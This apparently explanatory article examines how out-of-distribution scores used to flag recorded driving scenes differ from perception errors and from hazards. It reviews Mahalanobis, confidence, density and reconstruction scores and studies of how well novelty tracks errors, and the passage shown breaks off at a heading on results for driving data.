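# Novelty versus hazard in flagged driving scenes

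## What do "novel" and "hazardous" mean for a driving scene?

Out-of-distribution detection is a machine learning technique for recognising inputs unlike those in a model's training data. Developers of automated vehicles use it, together with simpler rules, to search the recordings their cars make. A fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so software has to choose which scenes they review, and one way is to score each scene by how unfamiliar it is. This approach assumes that most errors in a car's perception system (the software that turns camera, lidar and radar readings into a list of objects and their positions) occur in scenes unlike its training data.

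An unfamiliar scene is sometimes dangerous, but not always. Suppose people in inflatable dinosaur costumes are dancing on a street corner at Halloween. Very few pedestrians in any training set look like that, but Waymo (2019), which runs driverless taxis, published camera video of people dressed this way in Arizona and wrote that its system recognises such an event as strange and the car proceeds more cautiously. Now suppose a pedestrian is standing between two parked cars on an ordinary street in dry daylight, with cars along both kerbs and only the pedestrian's head and one shoulder showing. The detector draws no box around the pedestrian, and the car does not slow down. This second example is invented, but no city driver would find it odd. A score for unfamiliarity would most likely rank the dinosaurs well above the street, although anyone looking for danger should want the street ranked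 higher.

### From recording to label

To flag a recorded scene is to select it for review because its score crossed a threshold or it matched a rule. Motional's *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) describes how one robotaxi company did this at the time. Each log holds the raw sensor data and the software's intermediate results, such as the objects it detected and the actions it planned. A perception system in the cloud, which is more powerful because it isn't limited to the computing available inside a car, automatically labels the same raw data. Motional uses those labels to compute hundreds of attributes, such as speed, lane and distance to the car, and stores them in a database. An engineer can then search for, say, every scene in which another car cut in front. Disagreement between the two systems also flags a scene. If the cloud system finds an object that the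 onboard system missed, the scene goes into a dataset of missed objects.

A score can replace the query. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, trained a detector at Waymo on a small labelled pool and ran it over a large unlabelled one. They scored each detected object's rareness by how few training objects resemble it in the features the detector computes. Human labellers started with the rarest objects and worked down the ranking until a fixed budget ran out. An automatic labeller handled the rest, and the team then retrained the detector on the combined data. The score applies only to boxes the detector has already drawn, so on the street with the parked cars, a pedestrian the detector misses has no score.

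*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) lists storage, wireless bandwidth and the protection of personal data among the constraints on collecting data from customers' cars. Some selection therefore has to happen on board, before upload. The triggers the paper mentions include emergency reactions by the system and unexpected takeovers by the driver, which depend on what the car or driver did rather than on how the scene looked. After upload, a reviewer discards the scene, inspects it further, sends it for labelling or escalates it. The final label records what was really in the scene, according to a person or a stronger model.

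### Novel compared with what?

The training distribution is the notional source of a model's training examples, a certain mix of cities, seasons, sensors and traffic. Engineers can't inspect that source, only the sample drawn from it, so somebody has to decide how far an input may differ from the sample before it counts as out-of-distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed definition of the term.

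In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed how hard it is to say where a training distribution ends by brightening an image classifier's test photographs. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the original photographs, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3, and 37.9% at 4. Any of those steps could serve as the boundary. They argue that, strictly speaking, only the training examples are unambiguously inside the distribution.

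Under covariate shift, the inputs look different from the training data but each still has the same correct label; in symbols, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Under semantic shift, a kind of object appears for which the model has no class. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road when the model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no dog class. The terms are not settled, and this paper calls such cases "novelty" and uses "semantic shift" for known classes with odd attributes or in odd positions, such as an overturned truck. By the definitions above, a pedestrian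 in a dinosaur costume is an example of covariate shift, since the correct label is still "pedestrian".

Novelty is relative to a dataset. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to meet pedestrians carrying surfboards, which are ordinary there but were absent from its data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as a sample whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so a sample stops being a corner case once it is added to the training set. The paper also cites an earlier taxonomy that lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that let drivers stop watching the road at the time worked only in traffic jams.

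Difficulty is distinct from both novelty and hazard. Jiang and colleagues separate rare objects from hard ones. A detector has trouble with a rare object, such as a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, because the training set has few similar examples, and adding more would help. A hard object is ambiguous however much data there is, typically because something hides most of it or because it is so far away that only a few lidar points land on it. One of their methods filters out objects that have 200 or fewer lidar points or are at least 50 metres away, so that hard cases don't crowd out the rare ones. The pedestrian between the parked cars is a hard object, and can remain difficult to detect even if the training set has thousands of similar scenes.

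### When is perception wrong?

Error needs a different yardstick from novelty. Guérin and colleagues write Ω(x) for the true answer on an input x and f(x) for the model's output, and define the scope of the model as

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

That is the set of inputs, out of all possible inputs X, on which the model is correct. The training set does not appear in the definition. Swap in another network with the same training data and the scope will probably change, while the training distribution stays where it was. (For an object detector someone must also decide what counts as equality, since a predicted box never coincides exactly with the object.)

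Inputs can fall outside a model's scope for different reasons, which Hodge and colleagues illustrate with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, meaning the conditions its developers designed it for. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail on a particular sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings work poorly for that sign. More data of the same sort may not fix this last failure.

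Crossing novelty with correctness gives four combinations:

| | Perception correct | Perception wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel scene** | A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume, detected as a pedestrian | A dog on the road, in front of a model with no class for dogs |
| **Familiar scene** | A clearly visible pedestrian on a crossing, detected | A pedestrian half hidden between parked cars, missed |

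The costume and the half-hidden pedestrian are in the table because the training distribution and the model scope differ. Guérin and colleagues attribute the novel-but-correct cases to generalisation. A monitor that rejects everything novel raises false alarms on these cases and misses the familiar-but-wrong ones.

They add that under semantic shift a classifier cannot be correct, because none of its available answers is right. This is a little too strict for a car, since a driving system with a catch-all category for obstacles could brake for the dog without recognizing it as a dog.

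### Hazard and triggering condition

The table doesn't show whether anyone could get hurt. The usual vocabulary for describing hazards comes from ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarizes the causes as incomplete requirements and technical limitations of the system.

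ISO (2022) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to such behaviour. ISO's example is an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. It exposes a weakness already present in the system, such as poor classification.

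Triggering conditions can be ordinary. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. A slower car ahead in the same lane on a curved road is enough to make the scenario hazardous, but a novelty score seems unlikely to flag it.

However, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", and that any definition pieced together from its other terms is circular. They define harm as injury to people, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour, including doing nothing, that can lead to a hazard. In their example, a truck ahead is carrying plates of ice, the automated car can observe the load only poorly, and the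 hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to adjust its distance. The standard's wording may change, since the catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists it as due for revision.

Harm also requires a situation in which the hazard can reach somebody. Braking hard for a road sign is more dangerous with a motorcycle close behind than on an empty highway. Sorting recorded scenes by hazard therefore means judging whether the vehicle's behaviour could have led to harm in each scene, given its speed, its planner and who else was there. Novelty depends on the input and the dataset, and error on the input and the model, whereas hazard depends on the vehicle and its situation.

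A scene can be hazardous without a perception error. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Waymo told the federal regulator the injuries were minor, and that the regulator opened an investigation. If Waymo's account is accurate, perception worked. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish such cases from the corner cases of perception because the information that matters is missing from the current image. Habits help here, such as driving slowly near parked cars because children can appear.

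### Unknown to whom?

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

- Area 1: known, not hazardous
- Area 2: known, hazardous
- Area 3: unknown, hazardous
- Area 4: unknown, not hazardous

A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour. For Area 2, the developer evaluates the risk and, where necessary, modifies the function until the risk is acceptable. For Area 3, the developer tests widely enough to argue that the remaining undiscovered scenarios are acceptably unlikely to cause hazardous behaviour. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk, which also depends on how often the scenarios occur and how severe their outcomes are.

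"Unknown" refers to what the engineers have identified, while "novel" refers to what the training data contains, so a novelty score does not necessarily lead to Area 3. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) traces unknown critical scenarios either to a factor nobody had thought of or to an unknown combination of known factors. For example, glare and sudden cut-ins are both common in driving data. A cut-in under glare may be dangerous for a particular car even though nobody has analysed it, and the training set may well contain a few. Motional's engineers admitted that no human can keep track of everything in their recordings, so a scene can be in the data for years and remain unknown in ISO's sense.

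Engineers can also know about things that are missing from the training set. The engineers of the European car know that Chinese signs exist, even if its training set has none. A scene flagged as novel can therefore fall in any of the four areas.

### Two senses of "benign"

People who review flags often call most of them benign, which can mean either of two things. A flag is perceptually benign if the perception system's output was correct. It is behaviourally benign if the output was wrong but did not make the vehicle's behaviour hazardous. For example, the system might label a distant parked van a "truck", but the car still passes it as it should.

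The reported share of benign flags depends considerably on what counts as benign. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 flags and finds perception correct in 70, wrong without consequence in 25, and wrong with hazardous behaviour in 5 (the figures are invented). The benign share is 70% if only correct perception counts, and 95% if harmless errors count too.

The two judgements also need different evidence. A reviewer can tell whether perception was correct from sensor data and a trustworthy label. Judging whether an error was harmless also requires knowing what the car did or planned to do and who was nearby, and sometimes guessing what would have happened a second later. The Santa Monica recording doesn't fit well under either heading. According to Waymo, the detection was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the bounding boxes would mark the scene benign.

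## What does an out-of-distribution score measure?

An out-of-distribution score is a number calculated from an input and a model. Ideally, it would be the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution. Nobody can calculate that without knowing what other distributions inputs could come from, so every method calculates something easier instead.

Most scores use the inside of a neural network that somebody has already trained for another job. A classifier first turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, z = e(x), often several hundred of them. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax function turns those into probabilities that sum to one:

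p_k(x) = exp f_k(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

In the formulas below a higher score means a more novel input, though many papers use the opposite sign.

### Four kinds of score

The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features with the average features of each class. An engineer computes the mean μ_c of the training features in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean, measured in units of that spread:

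s_dist(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

An out-of-distribution score indicates whether a scene's features are far from those of every known class. The formula works best when each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors, lists this assumption as a main limitation.

Confidence scores ignore the features and look at the output. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) takes the probability of the winning class, so the novelty score is

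s_conf(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

This is high when the classifier hesitates between the labels it knows. The energy score is a close relative:

s_energy(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Energy therefore also reflects the overall strength of the evidence across all classes, which softmax discards.

A density score comes from a probability model p fitted to the training data, either to the raw inputs or to their features:

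s_dens(x) = −log p(x)

This score measures how rarely the fitted model would produce something like x. Schmidt and colleagues tried this on street images, using a network they had trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel. They averaged the network's features over each whole image and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the averages. As an alternative, they used the squared distance to the 50th-nearest training image, which is large where training images are sparse.

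The usual measure for such tests is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that familiar inputs usually score higher. The Gaussian mixture reached 0.998 on Indian roads and 0.999 on a set of images with fog, rain, snow and darkness. When Schmidt and colleagues instead averaged one network's uncertainty over all pixels, the AUROC fell to 0.10 and 0.30, so the network was usually less uncertain on the unfamiliar images than on Cityscapes.

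Those density results are very good, but they concern whole images from another country or in other weather. An odd object that fills 1% of the picture contributes only about 1% of the averaged features. Schmidt and colleagues look for unknown objects separately, pixel by pixel. (The rareness score that Jiang and colleagues used at Waymo avoids the dilution by scoring one detected object at a time.)

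Reconstruction error needs a different network. An autoencoder squeezes the input through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it as x̂. With n pixels, the score is

s_rec(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / n

A high score from an autoencoder means the network never learned to reproduce anything with the input's structure. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and flagged any image whose reconstruction error exceeded the 99th percentile of the training errors. This method flagged all 100 letters. When they left the digits 2, 3 and 5 out of the training set, it missed 83% of those digits, since an unseen digit has much the same strokes as a familiar one. A confidence score from an ordinary classifier caught 86 of 100 unseen digits but only 31 of 100 letters.

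A redesigned autoencoder with a narrower middle layer missed 8%. Comparing the classifier's label for the original image with its label for the autoencoder's copy reduced the misses to zero, but also flagged 20 of 100 familiar digits. These were small tests on very simple images, but Rausch and colleagues point out that the same problem arises on streets, where two photographs can look nearly identical even though the car must stop for pedestrians at a zebra crossing in one and may drive on in the other.

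### Two cars and a dog

An invented example with two features shows how the scores can differ. The first feature is shape and the second is lighting. Cars have their mean at (2, 0) and trucks at (−2, 0), both classes are equally common, and each feature has unit variance within a class. The classifier uses only shape and picks the class with the nearer mean. An engineer sets the threshold on squared distance at 9.21 because 99% of training examples have a smaller squared distance to their own class mean.

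The model now receives three inputs. The first is a car of average shape in very unusual light, at (2, 6). The second is a boxy car in normal light, at (−0.2, 0). The third is a dog, at (−2, 0.3). Dogs are absent from the training data, but this one's shape feature matches a truck's.

| Input | Classifier's answer | Squared distance | Top probability | −log density | Copying error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
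| Car in odd light | Car (right) | 36 | 0.9997 | 20.5 | 36 |
| Boxy car | Truck (wrong) | 3.24 | 0.69 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Dog | Truck (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.9997 | 2.6 | 0.09 |

(The copying error is the squared error of an autoencoder with room for a single number. It keeps shape, which varies more across the training set, and rebuilds the lighting as average.)

The car in odd light scores 36 and is flagged, although the classifier labels it correctly. The boxy car is 1.8 units from the truck mean and 2.2 from the car mean, so it scores 3.24 and passes, although the classifier labels it incorrectly. Density and copying error rank the two cars in the same order as distance. Confidence reverses the order because the boxy car lies near the boundary between the classes and the lighting doesn't affect the classifier's output. None of the four scores picks out the dog.

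### Are these the wrong questions?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures like the dog follow from how people build these scores. A classifier learns whatever separates its training classes from one another, but training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. Distance therefore measures whether the features are unusual, and confidence measures whether the classifier is uncertain between known labels, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

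A small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that a random dog picture scored higher than a random picture from the familiar classes only about 54 times in 100.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of this error no scoring formula could fix, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained an oracle, a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learns from the features of both familiar and novel images. Where the oracle still confused the two groups on images it had not seen, they concluded that the features don't contain the difference. They call the shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error. The shortfall is a reasonable estimate, but "irreducible"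 is slightly too strong because another method might find a curved boundary that a linear oracle misses.

The features often do contain the difference, mixed with unrelated information. Li and colleagues compressed the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for the novel images being tested. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap that the oracle had shown could be closed. But directions that improved detection for one set of novel images worsened it for others, so a fleet operator can't choose them in advance without knowing what novel things the cars will meet.

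The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant features without that knowledge. It subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. In the two-feature example the lighting term cancels, so the car in odd light drops from 36 to −0.8, the same score as a completely ordinary car and the dog. The boxy car now ranks highest, at 3.23. Li and colleagues found that this correction brought negligible gains or made detection worse on vision transformers, whereas *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found improvements in most settings, the largest for networks pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The correction seems worth trying, though it can't supply a feature that the network never learned.

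A low confidence score reflects uncertainty about the label, which can be high even when the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so networks label them with low confidence even though the training data came from the same source. Confidence scores separated these photographs from truly novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A half-hidden pedestrian could likewise lower the confidence of a car's detector even if the training set were full of half-hidden pedestrians.

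Novel images can also score as familiar. Li and colleagues trained a small network on automobiles and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. In a larger comparison, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of novel images that also passed. This share, called FPR@95, is the fraction of novel images that a search for novelty would miss. Averaged over 14 networks and three sets of novel images, it was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for energy.

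### Ensembles, larger models and generative models

A common response is to ask several models instead of one. If p is the vector of class probabilities, Θ the model's uncertain parameters, Y the label and H the entropy, then

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I(Y; Θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term is the average uncertainty of the individual models, and the second, the mutual information I, is their disagreement, usually called epistemic uncertainty. Researchers estimate this disagreement with an ensemble of separately trained networks, hoping that the networks agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on others.

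Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although the world still contains just as many novel things. They tested this by treating only the last layer of a network as uncertain and training it on more and more examples of airplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection of novel images got worse, approaching that of a single model. They have a point, because I(Y; Θ) concerns labels rather than novelty. But the experiment is weaker evidence against full ensembles, because a linear last layer has little freedom left once it has plenty of data. Large networks trained separately might agree on every familiar image and still disagree on an unfamiliar one.

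Larger models are better at detecting novel images. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, the confidence scores of a small ResNet-18 missed 83% to 86% of the novel images. Those of the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, missed 45% to 56%. Even with that network, the oracle had an error of over 5%, and the best available score did much worse than the oracle.

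A generative model learns what the training data look like without needing class labels. Its density seems closer to what an engineer wants, but can't determine on its own how likely an input x is to be novel. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the denominator gives no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and novel data from one centred on 2, both with unit variance. The true density of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally novel, although nearly all novel points are on the right, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gets 0.92 because it ranks larger numbers as more novel.

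The same thing happened with real features. Deliberately worsening a Gaussian mixture's fit to ImageNet features made it steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed on pictures of textures, which it could often rebuild accurately without having trained on them. In 2022, Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* had already argued for likelihood ratios over plain densities. But a ratio needs some model of the novel inputs, which is again missing.

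A network trained on examples of novelty can still miss novel inputs that don't resemble those examples. Li and colleagues taught a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where the novel inputs differ every time.

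### How well does the criticism hold up?

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and largely agrees with them. Across 19 settings with documents, text and images, a classifier that had seen the novel class recognised it with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors that had not seen it did worse. But the size of the gap varied widely. When office memos were withheld, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937, compared with 0.985 for the classifier that had seen them. For one newsgroup, the detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60, compared with 0.882 for the classifier.

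Balachandran also found that some bad scores result from flaws in the benchmark. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing, because memos were still in the training data and the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley and Culbertson (2026) tested 59 pairings of a pretrained network with a vision or language task. They found that the networks' existing features supported accurate detection without class labels, and that the choice of score mattered less as the networks grew. But accuracy depends heavily on the test images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. All combinations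 of the eight networks and 21 scores tested missed at least 51% of these pictures.

When a model that matches images with words was given the names of the unseen classes on the same benchmark, the misses fell to 6.0%. This fits what Li and colleagues say about irrelevant features, since the information was available and the detector lacked only guidance about which features to use. Motional's engineers can search for surfboards by name once somebody has thought of them. A novelty score is supposed to help with things nobody has thought of, so the 51% figure seems more relevant to its purpose.

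The result also depends on how engineers trained the network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 scores to 56 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. The pairing of score and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Some techniques that raise accuracy also move features closer together, so familiar and novel inputs overlap more. A fleet operator who retrains the perception network may therefore get different flags on the same roads, even with the same formula and threshold.

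### Checking for the features a model relies on

A recent proposal is to check whether the model has found the information its task requires, rather than whether the input is unusual. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried this on a network that locates the four corners of a runway in an image taken during approach.

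The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues built a dictionary of 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, so that any patch's description is approximately the sum of at most eight atoms. Their images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. If an atom appears about equally often in all four, they count it as content, such as a runway edge or a threshold marking. Otherwise they count it as style, such as one simulator's way of drawing grass. The network put about 82% of its weight on content atoms when it located the corners.

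The monitor then checks which atoms are present. With a_j = 1 if atom j is active in the image and 0 if not, it computes

P(in scope) = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because b can't be positive, an image in which the monitor finds nothing counts as out of scope. Each atom it does find can only raise the probability. A penalty on the weights β_j left 34 of the 512 atoms in use, and 78% of those were content. The AUROC was 0.96.

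In the two-feature example, a monitor of this kind would use shape and ignore lighting, so the car in odd light should pass. The dog would still pass, because its shape matches a truck's.

The 0.96 measures only how well 34 atoms can tell whether a runway is in view, because the out-of-scope images were crops of the same photographs with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test did not check whether the atoms reveal when the network puts a visible corner in the wrong place. Valentin and colleagues call a failed check "out-of-model-scope", but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses that phrase, as Guérin and colleagues did, for inputs on which the model fails. The split into content and style also depends on the image sources. If all four have clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky counts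 as content. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on content almost as heavily (80%) as the pretrained one, but its mean error on test images was 7.4 pixels, against 4.4 for the pretrained one.

The idea is harder to apply to cars than to landing aircraft, because a landing aircraft should have a runway ahead, while a street may or may not have a pedestrian in it. If the features for "pedestrian" are absent, the street may be empty, or the network may have missed a person standing between two parked cars. A monitor that only checks for those features can't distinguish these cases.

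## How closely does novelty track perception error?

Most of the AUROC figures above measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from novel ones. An operator who wants to find a fleet's mistakes needs a different test, in which researchers run the perception model, mark its outputs as right or wrong, and measure how well the score separates the two. Both tests can use the same images, model and formula, so readers can easily mistake a good result on novelty for evidence about errors.

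### A perfect novelty detector

Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a novelty detector would catch if it always identified novelty correctly. They used classifiers for three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which holds house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of novel images. Three sets came from classes the network didn't know, three were test images made brighter, blurrier or more coarsely pixelated, and three were adversarial, meaning test images with small changes calculated to make the network fail. This gave 27 datasets, or 54 scenarios with two network architectures.

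The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they didn't need a real detector and could simulate one that rejects every novel image and accepts every familiar one. They compared its decisions with the network's errors. Recall is the share of errors that the detector rejected, and precision is the share of rejected images that the network got wrong.

For unseen classes, the median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93, so typically more than 7% of the errors went unflagged, all of them on familiar images. Precision was 1 by definition, because any answer on an unseen class is wrong. Recall was lower for images with changed appearance and adversarial images. Precision was lower too, because the networks still labelled many of the altered images correctly.

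Simple algebra explains both results. Let e_F be the network's error rate on familiar images, e_N its error rate on novel ones, and r the number of familiar images for each novel one. For a perfect novelty detector,

precision = e_N

recall = e_N / (e_N + r·e_F)

The classifier in the earlier brightness example was wrong on 6.3% of the original photographs and 44.8% at a brightness factor of 3, the factor used in this experiment. The bright set is a copy of the test set, so r = 1. Recall is therefore 88% and precision is 45%, which means that more than half of the images the perfect detector rejects were classified correctly.

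Recall also depends heavily on r, and benchmarks usually contain far more novelty than a road does. Suppose only one image in 100 came from an unknown class and the classifier kept its 6.3% error rate on the other 99. A perfect novelty detector would still have a precision of 1, but it would catch 1 / (1 + 99 × 0.063), or about 14%, of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance, maximum softmax probability and energy. Another, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the training features of each class and rejects anything that falls outside. The team compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were detecting novelty or errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for novelty. An operator who chooses a monitor by its score on a novelty benchmark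 may therefore choose the wrong one for finding errors.

Whether a monitor is meant to detect novelty or errors also affects how an engineer should build it. Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but statistically clear. An engineer building a pure novelty detector would have no reason to leave these images out, since training images are familiar even when the network misclassifies them.

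The percentages come from classifiers that assign one label to each small image, so they don't transfer to driving systems. The algebra still applies, because any perception model makes some errors on familiar inputs.

### Combining novelty with confidence

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared how well novelty scores and confidence scores detect classifier errors on a wider range of images, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The novelty methods did best when the new classes looked nothing like the familiar ones, such as when a classifier of animals and vehicles was shown house numbers. When known classes changed in appearance, plain softmax confidence usually did better.

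More recent work treats novelty and confidence scores as complementary. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a classifier's answer only if the input passes one threshold for novelty and another for confidence. They want the system to accept correct answers on familiar images and reject both misclassified images and images from new classes.

The error measure was the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over all levels of strictness. The classifier was a transformer that labels 81.8% of ImageNet test images correctly. When the new classes resembled the known ones, softmax confidence alone gave an average error of 24.1%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance reduced it to 22.6%. When the new classes were very different, adding the distance reduced the error from 9.8% to 7.7%. Energy alone did much worse, with errors of 35.6% for similar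 classes and 21.4% for very different ones. Combining novelty with confidence therefore reduces error, especially when the inputs are very different from the known classes.

Even these gains are optimistic. The calculation picks the best pair of thresholds after the results are known, so adding a second score can never make the figure worse. In a smaller test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using one set of novel images and then applied them to another. They measured F1, which combines the precision and recall of the accepted answers and has a maximum of 100. Confidence alone scored 24.4, novelty alone 24.9 and both together 26.0. With thresholds chosen in hindsight, the scores were 27.2, 30.3 and 31.9. A fleet keeps meeting new kinds of novelty, so its operator is closer to the first case, where adding novelty to confidence gained 1.6 points, than to the second, where it gained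 4.7.

### Finding a runway

Dario and colleagues tested how well three monitors flag errors by a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or drew a box where there was no runway. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training set.

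The position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the approach path the designers specified. The image monitor, which is the novelty detector, measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and flags an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The output monitor works much like Outside-the-Box. It flags a detection if its values in the network's last layer fall outside boxes drawn around the values for correct training detections. The percentages below follow from the rates Dario and colleagues published.

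| Monitor | Images flagged | Flags that were errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 20.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Image (novelty) | 19.1% | 21% | 20% |
| Output | 10.6% | 38% | 20% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 24% | 48% |

The novelty monitor flagged 19% of the images and caught 20% of the errors. Flagging the same number of images at random would catch about 19%, so the monitor was hardly better than chance on these images. The output monitor caught as many errors with just over half as many flags.

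The result was very different when Dario and colleagues damaged the images with noise, fog, added brightness or one of two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The network's error rate rose in all 15 cases. Under the strongest noise, it was wrong on 82% of images. The novelty monitor flagged all of those images, so it caught every error, whereas the output monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Under the strongest fog, however, the novelty monitor flagged 95% of the images although the network was still right on 71% of them.

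A better novelty score might improve results on the undamaged images, since four numbers describe an image very crudely. Dario and colleagues chose the method to illustrate the idea. They use "out-of-distribution monitor" only for methods that analyze the input alone, and would group the Mahalanobis distance on a network's own features with the output monitor. Some of the output monitor's advantage probably comes from information about how the network processed the image, which no measure of the raw image can provide.

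### Results on driving data

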